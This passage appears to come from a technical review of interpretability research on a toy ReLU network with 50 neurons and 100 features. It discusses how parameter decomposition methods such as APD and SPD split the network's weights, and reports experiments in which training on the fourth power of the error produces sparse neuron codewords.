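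These runs are better evidence for one part per feature than the one-layer run, because they started with 400 and 500 subcomponents per matrix and could have found many more than they did. Each input matrix is also smaller, with 25 or 17 rows, so the number of features is four or six times its rank.

The subcomponents' contributions again closely matched the target's, but in the two-layer network, unlike those with one or three layers, they tended to be slightly too large, the opposite of APD's shrinkage. Since the subcomponents of an input matrix sum to the matrix, their contributions to a feature must sum to the target's contribution. If the main subcomponent contributes too much, the others must together subtract the excess.

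Bushnaq and colleagues do not know the cause and suggest that the settings may have been poor. Compared with the two-layer run, the three-layer run used half the importance coefficient, eight times as many hidden neurons in each importance function and four times as many training steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one setting. They also report that the results for both deeper networks depended on the random seed.

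### The disagreement over the output weights

Before running SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues had considered that W_out might contain either one mechanism per feature, each carrying that feature's result back to the residual stream, or a single mechanism carrying all the neurons' outputs back at once. APD had found about 100 parts, which fits the first possibility, and SPD's result fits the second.

They had already tested SPD on a network where the correct decomposition was clearer. They took the storage network with 5 features in 2 dimensions and inserted an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, between the two steps. The identity matrix treats all features alike, so they expected SPD to keep it as one unit made of two rank-one pieces, both in use on nearly every input. SPD found two pieces in the identity matrix and five in the storage weights, while APD failed on this network.

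Counting dimensions gives a stronger argument than any in the paper that the compressed computation network's W_out has no exact split by feature. In such a split, each subcomponent's V_c must have a dot product of zero with the directions of the other 99 features. This is possible in W_in because the features arrive along 100 independent directions. But W_out receives the outputs of 50 neurons, so the 100 features arrive as 100 directions in a 50-dimensional space. Any 99 of these directions will normally span the whole space, so only a V_c of zero meets the condition.

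An approximate split introduces errors on every input, and no ReLU follows W_out to remove them. So it makes sense to leave a matrix whole when the network uses it as a single linear map.

The argument rules out 100 separate parts, but it doesn't show that W_out is one indivisible part. One could also split W_out by neuron into 50 pieces, each of which would matter only when its neuron fires. Since each feature relies mainly on several neurons, most pieces would have low importance on any one input, so the importance penalty should be lower than if all 50 stayed in use. Bushnaq and colleagues write in one place that many of the 50 subcomponents respond to a single feature, and in another that all 50 always act together. Only the second description would make W_out a single part, and they grouped the subcomponents by inspection. Finding 50 subcomponents doesn't resolve this, because any exact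 split of a rank-50 matrix into rank-one pieces needs at least 50.

They attribute APD's answer to Braun and colleagues choosing a poor value for k, the average number of active components per sample. To keep W_out whole, APD would need one component for W_out whenever any feature is active, and another for each active feature's input weights. At least one feature is active in 63% of samples, and the average sample has one active feature, so APD would need 1.63 active components on average. Braun and colleagues set k to only 1.28. But negative features on their own hardly activate the neurons. If only positive features need components, the average falls to about 0.9, which would have fit within k.

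Even a larger k might not have kept W_out whole. APD's simplicity loss would penalize 50 singular values each time a component containing all of W_out was active, but only one for a component with a single feature's output weights. The loss therefore pushed APD towards splitting W_out at any k, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not report an APD run with a larger k that kept it whole.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also argues that SPD reproduces the target's computation more cleanly than APD. Some APD components partly represented a second feature, while SPD's importances show no such overlap in W_in. This is good evidence that SPD split W_in better, but it provides little evidence about W_out.

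Their last reason is that the result matches a theory of computation in superposition that they had not yet published. In the forum discussion, one of the authors explained that giving each circuit its own path from the neurons back to the residual stream adds a lot of noise, and that using W_out as one linear map is often about the best a network can do. He had assumed the opposite in earlier work until Linda Linsefors corrected him.

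*Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) gives a corrected theory for networks with several layers. In its construction, active circuits leak small signals into inactive ones, and in the next layer these signals return to the active circuits as noise. The largest errors therefore appear only from the second layer on, so a network with one layer of neurons does not have to suppress them. The construction also leaves out the residual stream. For both reasons, it offers little direct support for a claim about W_out in the one-layer network. The comparison with theory also assumes that the network computes in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* disputes this, tracing the network's low loss to the mixing matrix.

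### How many subcomponents SPD can find

The reader who pointed out the exact solution for W_in also objected to SPD more generally. The reader argued that when features share weights, the parts that serve them should sum to more than the network's weights, because the same weights belong to several parts. The faithfulness loss does not allow this. By this argument, SPD would find one part per feature only if the features were linearly independent in the matrix's input, and would otherwise return the whole matrix.

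The first half of the objection fits the shared neuron in the APD example, because both features need all of that neuron's output weights. The author replied that in the theory of circuits in superposition, the circuits' weights do sum to the whole network's weights, and that he could not find a general theory in which they don't. On this view, the shared output weights belong to neither feature and should stay together.

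He also rejected the second half, saying that SPD leaves a matrix whole only if the network uses it as one linear map. If a nonlinear function such as the ReLU follows the matrix, SPD will usually split it into many subcomponents.

The results in the paper do not clearly favour either account:

| Matrix | Shape | How the features arrive | Subcomponents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage weights | 2 × 5 | 5 features in 5 dimensions | 5 |
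| Inserted identity | 2 × 2 | 5 features in 2 dimensions | 2 |
| W_in | 50 × 1000 | 100 features in 1000 dimensions | 100 |
| W_out | 1000 × 50 | 100 features in 50 dimensions | 50 |

In each row, the number of subcomponents equals the number of independent directions along which the features arrive, as the reader's rule predicts. The rows also fit the author's rule, because a ReLU follows W_in but not W_out or the identity. The storage network gives the author's rule some further support. It uses the transpose of its storage weights to read five overlapping features back out of two dimensions, and the ReLU after that step can cut off interference between the features.

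Separating the two rules would require a matrix that receives more features than its input has dimensions and is followed by a ReLU. The reader also suspected that SPD could never find more subcomponents than the length of a matrix's longer side. If so, it could not decompose a layer that computed 500 things with 200 neurons and inputs and outputs of width 100. The author was fairly confident that no such limit exists, but conceded that none of the paper's toy networks shows this directly. His only example was a weight matrix in a tiny language model, where SPD had found far more subcomponents than the length of the longer side, and he warned against relying on this preliminary result.

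## Whether one component per feature shows computation in superposition

APD and SPD both split the input weights of a 50-neuron network into 100 parts, one for each feature. This count alone doesn't show that the network computes 100 functions, which it could only do in superposition with 50 neurons. The APD and SPD papers don't draw that conclusion from the count alone, but they do describe each part as implementing one feature's function. Bushnaq and colleagues also write that SPD can identify computations in superposition because it can use more subcomponents than the length of a matrix's shorter side. SPD needs that freedom to describe a network that computes in superposition, but it may also use it on networks that don't.

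### Why the parts follow the features

The argument here comes from the network's equations, not from a published experiment. When only one feature is active, only its column of the effective input weights has any effect. A method that rewards leaving components out can therefore put that column in its own component, drop all the others and still give every neuron the right input.

Other exact splits need more parts per input than the split by column. A split by neuron needs five parts for a feature that uses five neurons, and singular value decomposition needs nearly all of its 50 parts for a typical feature. The split by column needs one part per active feature, and each sample has one active feature on average, so SPD's penalty on importance favours this split.

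None of this depends on what the columns do. If W_in and W_out were random and untrained, the effective input weights would still have 100 nonzero columns, and SPD should still find 100 parts.

SPD can find one component per feature even in a matrix whose columns don't feed directly into a ReLU. In the storage network, it found five components in the matrix that compresses five features into two dimensions, although the ReLU acts only after a later matrix has read the features back out. The first matrix only stores features, so finding more components than a matrix's rank is not evidence of nonlinear computation.

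The count also depends on the inputs. If features 7 and 42 were always active together with equal values, the neurons would only receive the sum of the two columns, and one part could serve both features. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports what looks like the same merging in a four-block language model. A decomposition for just two short prompts used 77 subcomponents, while the same prompts activate 1,708 in a decomposition trained on general text.

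### Three networks with 50 neurons

The table applies the column argument to three networks that could all have 50 neurons and 100 features.

| Network | Nonzero columns | Parts expected in W_in | Published decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive solution | 50 | 50 | None known |
| Lowers its loss by using the mixing matrix | 100 | 100 | APD and SPD both found 100 |
| Computes in superposition | 100 | 100 | None known |

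In the naive solution, the 50 ignored features have columns of zeros and need no parts. A network that exploits the mixing and one that computes in superposition both respond to every feature, so all their columns are nonzero. Finding 100 parts therefore rules out the naive solution but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

Only the middle row has been tested, because the mixing experiments place the original network there. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote in July 2026 that they "can and will" use their network, trained on the fourth power of the error, to test APD and SPD, but their paper doesn't include that test.

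The naive solution would be an easy control. One could produce it by training on clean labels with the squared error, then run SPD with the original settings. SPD would start with 100 subcomponents, so about half of them should fall out of use. If all 100 stayed important, a count of 100 would not rule out even the naive solution.

The count is also less clear-cut for real weights than in the table. A trained network may respond faintly to a feature that it mostly ignores, and whether SPD counts the faint column depends on the importance coefficient. The rough importance formula in the previous section gives an idea of the threshold. With a feature value of 0.75 and the coefficient that Bushnaq and colleagues used, a column with 7% of the usual effect on the outputs gets an importance of about one half. With a coefficient ten times smaller, a column with 2% of the usual effect gets the same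 importance.

The count can also be too low. Suppose features 7 and 42 both use the same single neuron. Their columns are proportional, so one rank-one subcomponent can serve both. At a feature probability of 0.01, two separate subcomponents have a total importance of 0.02 per sample on average, while a joint one has 0.0199. The difference is so small that SPD barely favors either arrangement. A network in which each of the 50 neurons serves two features could therefore yield anything from 50 to 100 parts, even though all its features share neurons. The original network avoids this ambiguity because each feature uses several neurons in its own proportions.

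Distinguishing a network that exploits the mixing from one that computes in superposition requires looking at the outputs. For example, when feature 42 is active, a network that exploits the mixing changes the other 99 outputs by amounts that correlate with column 42 of M. On clean labels, any such changes are errors.

The comparisons published for APD and SPD could not have shown this difference because they use neuron contributions, which leave out the other 99 outputs. A decomposition could match every contribution perfectly without revealing the mixing. One could instead pass each subcomponent of W_in through W_out and compare the result with M. But if the subcomponents are faithful, this only divides up the product W_out W_in, and *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* had already found that the whole product correlates with M.

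### What "ground truth" meant for this network

Bushnaq and colleagues treat the network's mechanisms as known, but they did not derive them from the trained weights. They inferred one subcomponent of W_in per function from the network's low loss, which they attributed to shared neurons. In a footnote, they refer readers to Bhagat and colleagues for further discussion of how the network "may be performing this task", which leaves the mechanism open.

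The expectation for W_in follows from the matrix's columns alone, so it still holds even though the low loss turned out to have another cause. For the same reason, SPD's success in confirming it provides little evidence about the mechanism. For W_out, there was no settled expectation to confirm.

In the forum discussion of SPD, a reader raised the mixing result as an objection, and one of the authors agreed that it made the network a worse testbed than they had hoped. The reader also objected that, unlike in a real network, training can't change how the features overlap, because the embedding is fixed.

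A task can sometimes determine the mechanism. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a special token appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the first appearance. It can do this only by moving information in two steps, first from the special token to its successor and then from the successor to the end of the sequence. SPD found this expected circuit.

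The ReLU task doesn't determine the mechanism in this way, since training on it can produce either the sparse or the dense solution.

Even in the transformer, the expected circuit didn't determine how many subcomponents SPD should find. SPD found one in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth. Christensen and Smith suggested afterwards that the sixth matrix needs a higher rank to distinguish 128 possible tokens. They write that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from removing parts.

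An experimenter can also plant a known mechanism in a model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking whether SPD recovers it as a single high-rank part. The same test would work here with handwritten weights for the naive solution, since the experimenter would know exactly which 50 features the weights were written for.

### What the network can still measure

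An experimenter can calculate the 100 exact subcomponents of W_in without knowing the network's algorithm, and compare a method's output with them. The network is therefore still a good test of whether the subcomponents a method finds sum to the weights, whether each contains only one feature's weights, and whether they have the right size. Experimenters can also use it to measure how much the result depends on the random seed, the number of subcomponents and the other settings. APD's trouble with k and its shrunken components are weaknesses on this test regardless of what the network computes.

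The network can't show that a method recognises computation in superposition, and there is no agreed answer for how W_out should be decomposed. It also doesn't test whether a method can separate features with linearly dependent input directions, because the 100 embedding directions are linearly independent.

Vigouroux and Sharkey used the original network in this limited way to test targeted parameter decomposition, which looks only for the parts that process chosen inputs. Everything else goes into a catch-all part, defined as the original matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents. On the chosen inputs, training removes the fractions of the catch-all and of the unneeded subcomponents whose removal most damages the output. The remaining subcomponents must therefore reproduce the output alone. On general inputs, training leaves the whole catch-all in place.

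The general inputs are needed because the chosen inputs alone leave most of a subcomponent undetermined. If only feature 5 is ever active, training determines how strongly the subcomponent responds to feature 5's direction but not to the other 99 features' directions. Removing such a subcomponent could disrupt unrelated features. Applying the importance penalty to the general inputs as well pushes the subcomponent's response to the other directions towards zero.

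Vigouroux and Sharkey chose features 5, 10 and 15 and recovered exactly three subcomponents of W_in, which stayed inactive on other features.

| | Full decomposition | Features 5, 10 and 15 only |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents found in W_in | 100 | 3 |
| Subcomponents needed at the start, per matrix | at least 100 | as few as 5 |
| Training steps to converge | about 2,500 | about 500 |

The shorter training saves less computation than the step counts suggest, because each targeted step runs one batch of chosen inputs and another of general inputs. Starting with fewer subcomponents, however, reduces the computation per step. Reconstruction error served as the proxy for success at different starting numbers, but it doesn't directly measure whether the subcomponents are separated by feature.

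They call this result a recovery of ground truth, but they compare it with a figure of 100 mechanisms that comes from parameter decomposition itself. This is not a problem for W_in, because its columns give the same answer. The test therefore evaluates the method, not the network's algorithm. By the column argument, the method should also find three parts in a naive solution that handles only features 5, 10 and 15.

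The targeted method probably can't settle the dispute over W_out either. Vigouroux and Sharkey show its results only for the input matrix of this network. On the storage network with the inserted identity matrix, the method recovered the whole rank-two matrix when they chose three features, but only the slice that a single feature used when they chose one. In the 50-neuron network, three features would use only a few of the 50 dimensions that W_out reads, so the method would return a small slice of W_out whether or not the matrix is one indivisible part.

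Most other recent work on parameter decomposition has moved to language models. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) replace SPD's purely random removals with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, and apply the new method, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, then tried VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. To test whether the parts were interpretable, they showed a language model four examples that activate a part and one that activates a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For the matrix from the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 20% for VPD's parts, the same as guessing, and 62% for those of their own method. The comparison comes from the makers of a competing method, and VPD might do better with other settings.

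Their explanation suggests a difficulty that can't be tested on the 50-neuron network. VPD's training signal for a matrix comes partly from changes in the model's final output, and in a deep model this signal has to pass through many later layers. In the one-layer network, only the ReLU, W_out and the fixed readout lie between W_in and the output.

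## Training the network on the fourth power of the error

With squared error and clean labels, a network with 50 neurons cannot beat the naive loss by sharing neurons to compute all 100 functions. Sharing can at best equal that loss when one feature is active, and collisions add further errors when several are. In a preprint dated 7 July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the task but trained the network on the fourth power of its errors, and argued that the resulting network computes in superposition. Heimersheim had also co-written the paper that introduced the original network and the one that traced its low loss to the mixing matrix.

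They credit the idea to a comment by Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the APD and SPD papers. The forum discussion of the mixing result contains a similar argument, that computation in superposition does many things at low precision and mainly keeps the worst errors small. Squared error doesn't reward that, but a loss that penalizes outliers more heavily might.

### The changed network

Removing the residual connection makes the mixing matrix zero, so the labels are simply ReLU(x_i). The main version also omits the embedding, which reduces the network to the plain layer of 50 neurons from the mixing experiments. The loss is now the average of

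(ŷ_i − ReLU(x_i))⁴

over all outputs and samples. The feature probability is 0.02, so a sample has two active features on average. Training took 100,000 steps of 8,192 samples each.

### Why the exponent matters

The fourth power penalizes a single large error much more than many small ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer this as an intuition. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, quantifies it.

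Suppose only one feature is active, with a value of 1. As before, the naive solution makes an error of 1 for half of the features, while sharing each neuron between two features gives two errors of 0.5.

The sharing can also extend over all 100 features. The most even solution projects the input onto a 50-dimensional subspace and treats every feature alike. It returns 0.5 at the active output. Because projecting a second time changes nothing, the squares of all 100 outputs also sum to 0.5. The active output contributes 0.25, so the squares of the other 99 sum to 0.25, and each of those outputs has a magnitude of about 0.05.

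| Arrangement | Errors when one feature equals 1 | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, averaged over all features | None for half the features, 1 for the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two features per neuron | 0.5 on two outputs | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Even projection | 0.5 on one output, about 0.05 on 99 | 0.5 | 0.064 |

The squared error can't tell the three apart. Under the fourth power, the even projection is nearly eight times better than the naive solution, because the 99 small errors add almost nothing. (If they vary in size like random numbers, their fourth powers sum to about 0.002.)

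The network can do better still by scaling up its output weights. If the active output rises from 0.5 to d, the other outputs grow in proportion, and their squares sum to d². The two totals are then

squares: (1 − d)² + d²

fourth powers: (1 − d)⁴ + 3d⁴/99

The sum of the squared errors is smallest at d = 0.5. The sum of the fourth powers is smallest at about d = 0.76, where it equals 0.013. The factor of 3 again assumes that the small errors vary like random numbers. If all 99 small errors were equally large, the factor would disappear, and the sum of the fourth powers would be smallest at d = 0.82.

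A network trained on the fourth power should therefore respond to each feature at roughly four fifths of full strength. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim activated one feature at a time, the output followed a ReLU with a slope of about 0.81, nearly the same for all 100 features. They attribute the shortfall to interference, as Braun and colleagues did for the original network.

When the squares of the errors have a fixed sum, spreading the errors over many outputs lowers the total for any exponent above 2, not only 4. At an exponent of 2.5, the even projection already has a total of about 0.25, half that of the naive solution.

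In a LessWrong post, Linda and Phil independently reached the same conclusion about the squared error. Linda had been training networks to implement more small circuits than they had neurons, with noise added to the inputs. She expected the networks to balance resisting noise against keeping the circuits distinguishable, but they used close to the smallest possible number of neurons per circuit and did not use superposition. She and Phil then trained tiny linear networks to pass three to five features through two neurons. With one feature active at a time, the squared error produced feature directions with no consistent pattern, some of them nearly overlapping, while the fourth power produced a clear pattern.

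They suspect that with one active feature, every arrangement that uses all the neurons has the same squared error once the readout is optimal. The projection argument confirms this, because with the best readout the two matrices multiply to a projection, and projecting T features onto D dimensions always leaves squared errors that sum to T − D. Something else must therefore determine which arrangement the network learns. In the 50-neuron network, it is probably the samples with several active features, where a neuron that serves only one feature has no collisions.

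### Evidence that the network computes all 100 functions

To measure how evenly a network handles its features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed the error on each feature's own output over samples in which that feature was positive. They divided the standard deviation of these 100 errors by their mean. This ratio is 0 if the network handles all features equally well, and 1 if it handles half of them perfectly and makes the same error on each of the others.

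| Exponent of the loss | Relative spread of error across features |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.031 |
| All tested values above 2 (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8) | 0.028 to 0.046 |

Repeating the training with other random seeds changed these values by at most 0.003. The squared error thus gives almost exactly the naive solution, and every larger exponent gives an even solution. The detailed analysis of the weights covers only the exponent of 4.

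An even spread across features would be weak evidence alone, because a network that always outputs zero also treats its features evenly, and so did the original network, whose advantage came from mixing. The low loss on clean labels is stronger evidence, because a network with only 50 neurons can't achieve a low error on all 100 features without sharing neurons between them. Measured by the fourth power of the error, the naive solution's loss is about 28 times the trained network's, and the loss of the "naive + offset" baseline, which imitates a bias for the ignored features, is 26 times as high.

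This result depends on the fourth power, because the new network should be worse than the naive solution by the original squared-error measure. With a response of 0.81, the squared error at the active output is about 0.04, and by the rank argument the squared leaks into the inactive outputs sum to at least 0.66 per feature on average. That gives a squared loss per feature of at least 0.115, against 0.0833 for the naive solution. The per-feature errors in the table don't show this because they leave out the inactive outputs. The fourth-power loss includes them but gives little weight to a leak of 0.08. So whether the network computes 100 functions well depends on whether many small errors matter less than a few large ones.

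The 50 ReLUs perform a nonlinear function for each of the 100 features. A purely linear network that returned 0.81 for an input of 1 would return −0.81 for −1, where the label is 0, but the trained network's response there is close to zero. The single-feature calculation looks more like storage than computation, since all the savings come from fitting 100 directions into 50 dimensions, but it covers only positive inputs.

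### One codeword per feature

The trained input weights fall into two separate groups. Most are slightly negative, around −0.02, and the rest are large and positive, around 0.34. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven neurons, 5.5 on average. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this set of neurons the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords.

There are more than two million ways to choose five neurons out of 50, so each of the 100 features can easily have a different codeword. Given the trained network's averages, two codewords share about half a neuron on average, so most pairs share one neuron or none.

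Suppose feature 42 has a value of 1 and all others are zero. The neurons in its codeword each receive about 0.34 and pass it on. The rest receive −0.02, which the ReLU turns into zero. The output weights turn this pattern of active neurons into a large value at output 42.

The benefit of using several neurons shows when features collide. Let feature 7 have a value of 0.8 and feature 42 a value of −0.6, and let their codewords have five neurons each and share one of them. With the typical weights, feature 7's neurons give:

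| Neurons in feature 7's codeword | Feature 7 alone | With feature 42 at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The shared neuron | 0.272 | 0.068 |
| Each of the other four | 0.272 | 0.284 |
| Sum over all five | 1.36 | 1.20 |

The shared neuron loses three quarters of its activation, but the sum falls by only 11%. In the earlier example with a single shared neuron, the whole response fell by three quarters.

The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. An exact inverse doesn't exist, because many sets of 100 feature values produce the same 50 neuron inputs. The pseudoinverse gives the set with the smallest sum of squares. The cosine between the trained output weights and the scaled pseudoinverse, both flattened into vectors, is 0.996, where 1 would mean that they were proportional. Because the codewords overlap little, the pseudoinverse also resembles a scaled transpose of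 the input weights, so each output depends mainly on the neurons in its own feature's codeword.

In a swap test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature onto the codeword neurons of another feature whose codeword had the same length. The second feature's output was then always the largest. This shows that a feature is identified by which neurons are active, not by the exact size of their activations. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the large weights vary by less than a fifth around their mean, so the activations look similar for every feature.

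### Networks built from three numbers

If the codewords really are the mechanism, it should be possible to build a working network from them. Let C be a matrix with a 1 wherever a neuron belongs to a feature's codeword and a 0 elsewhere. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set

W_in = aC + b(1 − C)

W_out = c W_in⁺

where W_in⁺ is the pseudoinverse. Only three numbers remain to fit: the weight a inside a codeword, the weight b outside it, and the scale c of the readout. With the trained network's codewords, the result has 1.13 times the trained loss.

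They also replaced the trained codewords with artificial ones. In a random code, each feature gets a random set of neurons. In a balanced code, each neuron also belongs to the same number of codewords. To reduce the overlaps between codewords, they repeatedly picked two features at random, swapped one neuron between their codewords, and kept the change if the sum of the squared overlaps did not rise.

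| Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Balanced code | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random code, reduced overlaps | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Balanced code, reduced overlaps | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, each weight fitted | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
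| Trained codewords, two values | Trained | 1.06 |
| Fully trained | Trained | 1.00 |

The artificial codes in the table use five neurons per feature. The best of them does as well as the trained codewords, so the particular codewords the network learned seem to matter little. Performance depends on the codewords having a suitable length, overlapping little and using all neurons about equally. This result is much stronger evidence than the swap test, because the artificial codes reproduce most of the network's performance without copying any of its weights.

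The scale c matters a great deal. An unscaled pseudoinverse gives a projection, which returns only about half of the active feature and, by the earlier estimate, has roughly 5 to 11 times the fourth-power error of the best scale. This would explain why two results appear to conflict. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim lost only 15% when they swapped a scaled pseudoinverse into their trained network, while Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, retrained the same kind of network and found that its readout beat the pseudoinverse by a factor of 6.6.

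### What remains unexplained

No hand-built network matches the trained one, and the remaining difference comes from both matrices. The large input weights differ, and forcing them to be equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which may compensate for their heavier load. Differences in load account for about 67% of the variation in the weights. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted each weight separately in a balanced code, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the weights still varied almost as much.

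The output weights also deviate slightly from a scaled pseudoinverse. The reason is unknown, but the deviation seems to matter little. When the output weights were forced to be a scaled pseudoinverse throughout training, the input weights adapted, and the loss was only 1.05 times that of the unrestricted network.

All their results are for a feature probability of 0.02, so they do not show how quickly the network's advantage disappears on denser inputs.

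### How much better than random weights

In an independent check, Borobia and colleagues trained 20 networks with 50 neurons and 100 features on each loss and compared them with random, untrained weights. They measured how well a linear readout could recover the features from the neurons' inputs, before the ReLU, when each feature is either on or off.

One of their measures is the smallest interference that any linear readout can achieve, relative to the theoretical minimum for 100 directions in 50 dimensions. The other is a threshold on the number of active features, below which a linear rule can always detect whether any given feature is on.

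| Input weights | Interference relative to the minimum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the squared error | 18.6 | 1.0 |
| Trained on the fourth power | 1.0006 | 4.5 |
| Random | 1.019 | 3.2 |

When the network is trained on the squared error, some features can't be read even when they are active alone, whereas training on the fourth power keeps features readable with up to four active at once. The same difference appeared in networks with up to 400 neurons, and in some with four features per neuron instead of two.

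But random weights come almost as close to the minimum interference as the trained ones and allow up to three active features. Low interference is therefore not evidence that training found a clever arrangement. As the number of neurons grows from 50 to 400, the trained network's threshold falls from 1.42 to 1.18 times that of random weights. This may be because the largest networks needed more training, since every size was trained for the same number of steps.

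The comparison understates what training achieves, because the thresholds ignore the ReLU. Random weights are negative as often as positive, so the ReLU destroys much of what they encode, whereas codewords survive because their weights are positive. Borobia and colleagues measured this effect by fitting a linear readout to the neurons' inputs and comparing it with each network's own output. On the trained networks with 50 neurons, the readout handled only 0.1 more active features on average than the network's own output. On random weights, it handled 2.45 more, although part of that difference comes from their untrained output weights.

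### Comparison with other codes

Hänni and colleagues proposed using random sparse connections to compute the AND of every pair of features, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider their own network an empirical example of that idea. In both, each feature connects to a small set of neurons, each neuron serves many features, and the readout combines several neurons so that a collision between features in one neuron has little effect on the output.

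The match is loose in other respects. A neuron in the AND construction needs at least two active features to fire, but one positive feature is enough in the ReLU network. The ReLU network also has to preserve the size of each feature, while the theory deals with true-or-false values. Its codewords are more regular than random ones, and this matters at this size because a random code has almost twice the trained network's loss.

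Training does not always find sparse codes. On the AND task, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that the learned network differed from the sparse construction in some key ways, and Newgas describes the circuits learned on this task as dense. The ReLU network therefore supports the claim that training can produce sparse codes, but a network does not necessarily learn the construction that is easiest to analyse.

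A closer relative is the network in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026). Its input is a weighted sum of a few tokens from a large vocabulary, and it has to assign equal probability to exactly those tokens, whatever their weights in the sum. The trained network gives each token a sparse set of neurons, much like a codeword. The network's large positive input weights and its negative output weights form exactly the same pattern.

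A Bloom filter stores a set in a row of bits. Each item has several positions, and adding an item switches them on. The filter reports an item as present if all its positions are on. It never misses an item that belongs to the set, but it occasionally reports one that doesn't, when other items have switched on all its positions. Gibson's network makes this kind of error. On rare inputs, it assigns a wrong token about the same probability as the correct ones, and the correct tokens' sets completely cover that token's set.

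The two networks use similar codes for different purposes. Gibson's network only has to detect which tokens are present, so its hidden layer can flatten differences in activation size. It even helps if two tokens in an input share neurons, because fewer neurons are on and a false match becomes less likely. In the ReLU network, a neuron shared by two active features mixes their sizes, so overlap between them always causes error.

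Much the same details remain unexplained in both networks. The large weights vary in size, the readout differs slightly from the idealised one, and the trained network outperforms the designed versions. Gibson also can't explain why the probabilities are as equal as they are. Neither network was trained on the squared error; Gibson's loss measures the difference between two probability distributions.

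### The embedded version and parameter decomposition

To keep the network useful as a test for parameter decomposition, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a version with the fixed random embedding of width 1000, still without the residual connection. The relative spread of error was again 0.031, and the codewords had the same lengths. The swap test succeeded in 99.9% of cases, and the three fitted numbers agreed to within 1%. Reading the outputs through the exact pseudoinverse of the embedding instead of its transpose changed the loss by less than 1%, so the imperfect readout no longer matters in this network.

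As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an APD or SPD run on this network. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether these methods can separate interference from a circuit's logic when the interference is known. The networks built from three numbers could be used for such a test, since the experimenter chooses every codeword and can calculate how much any two features interfere.

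The column argument implies that finding 100 parts in W_in would show little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained two other versions that would be more informative. One embeds 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the other embeds 1,000 features in 500 dimensions and has 500 neurons. In both, W_in receives more features than its input has dimensions, and a ReLU follows W_in.

This combination could settle the forum dispute between SPD's author and a reader over how many subcomponents the method can find. In the smaller network, W_in is a 50-by-50 matrix, so if SPD found one subcomponent per feature, it would exceed the limit the reader suspected. Researchers would first need to check the mechanism, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not examine the codewords in either network. The relative spread of error, 0.20 in the smaller network and 0.06 in the larger one, suggests that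 both share neurons among all their features.
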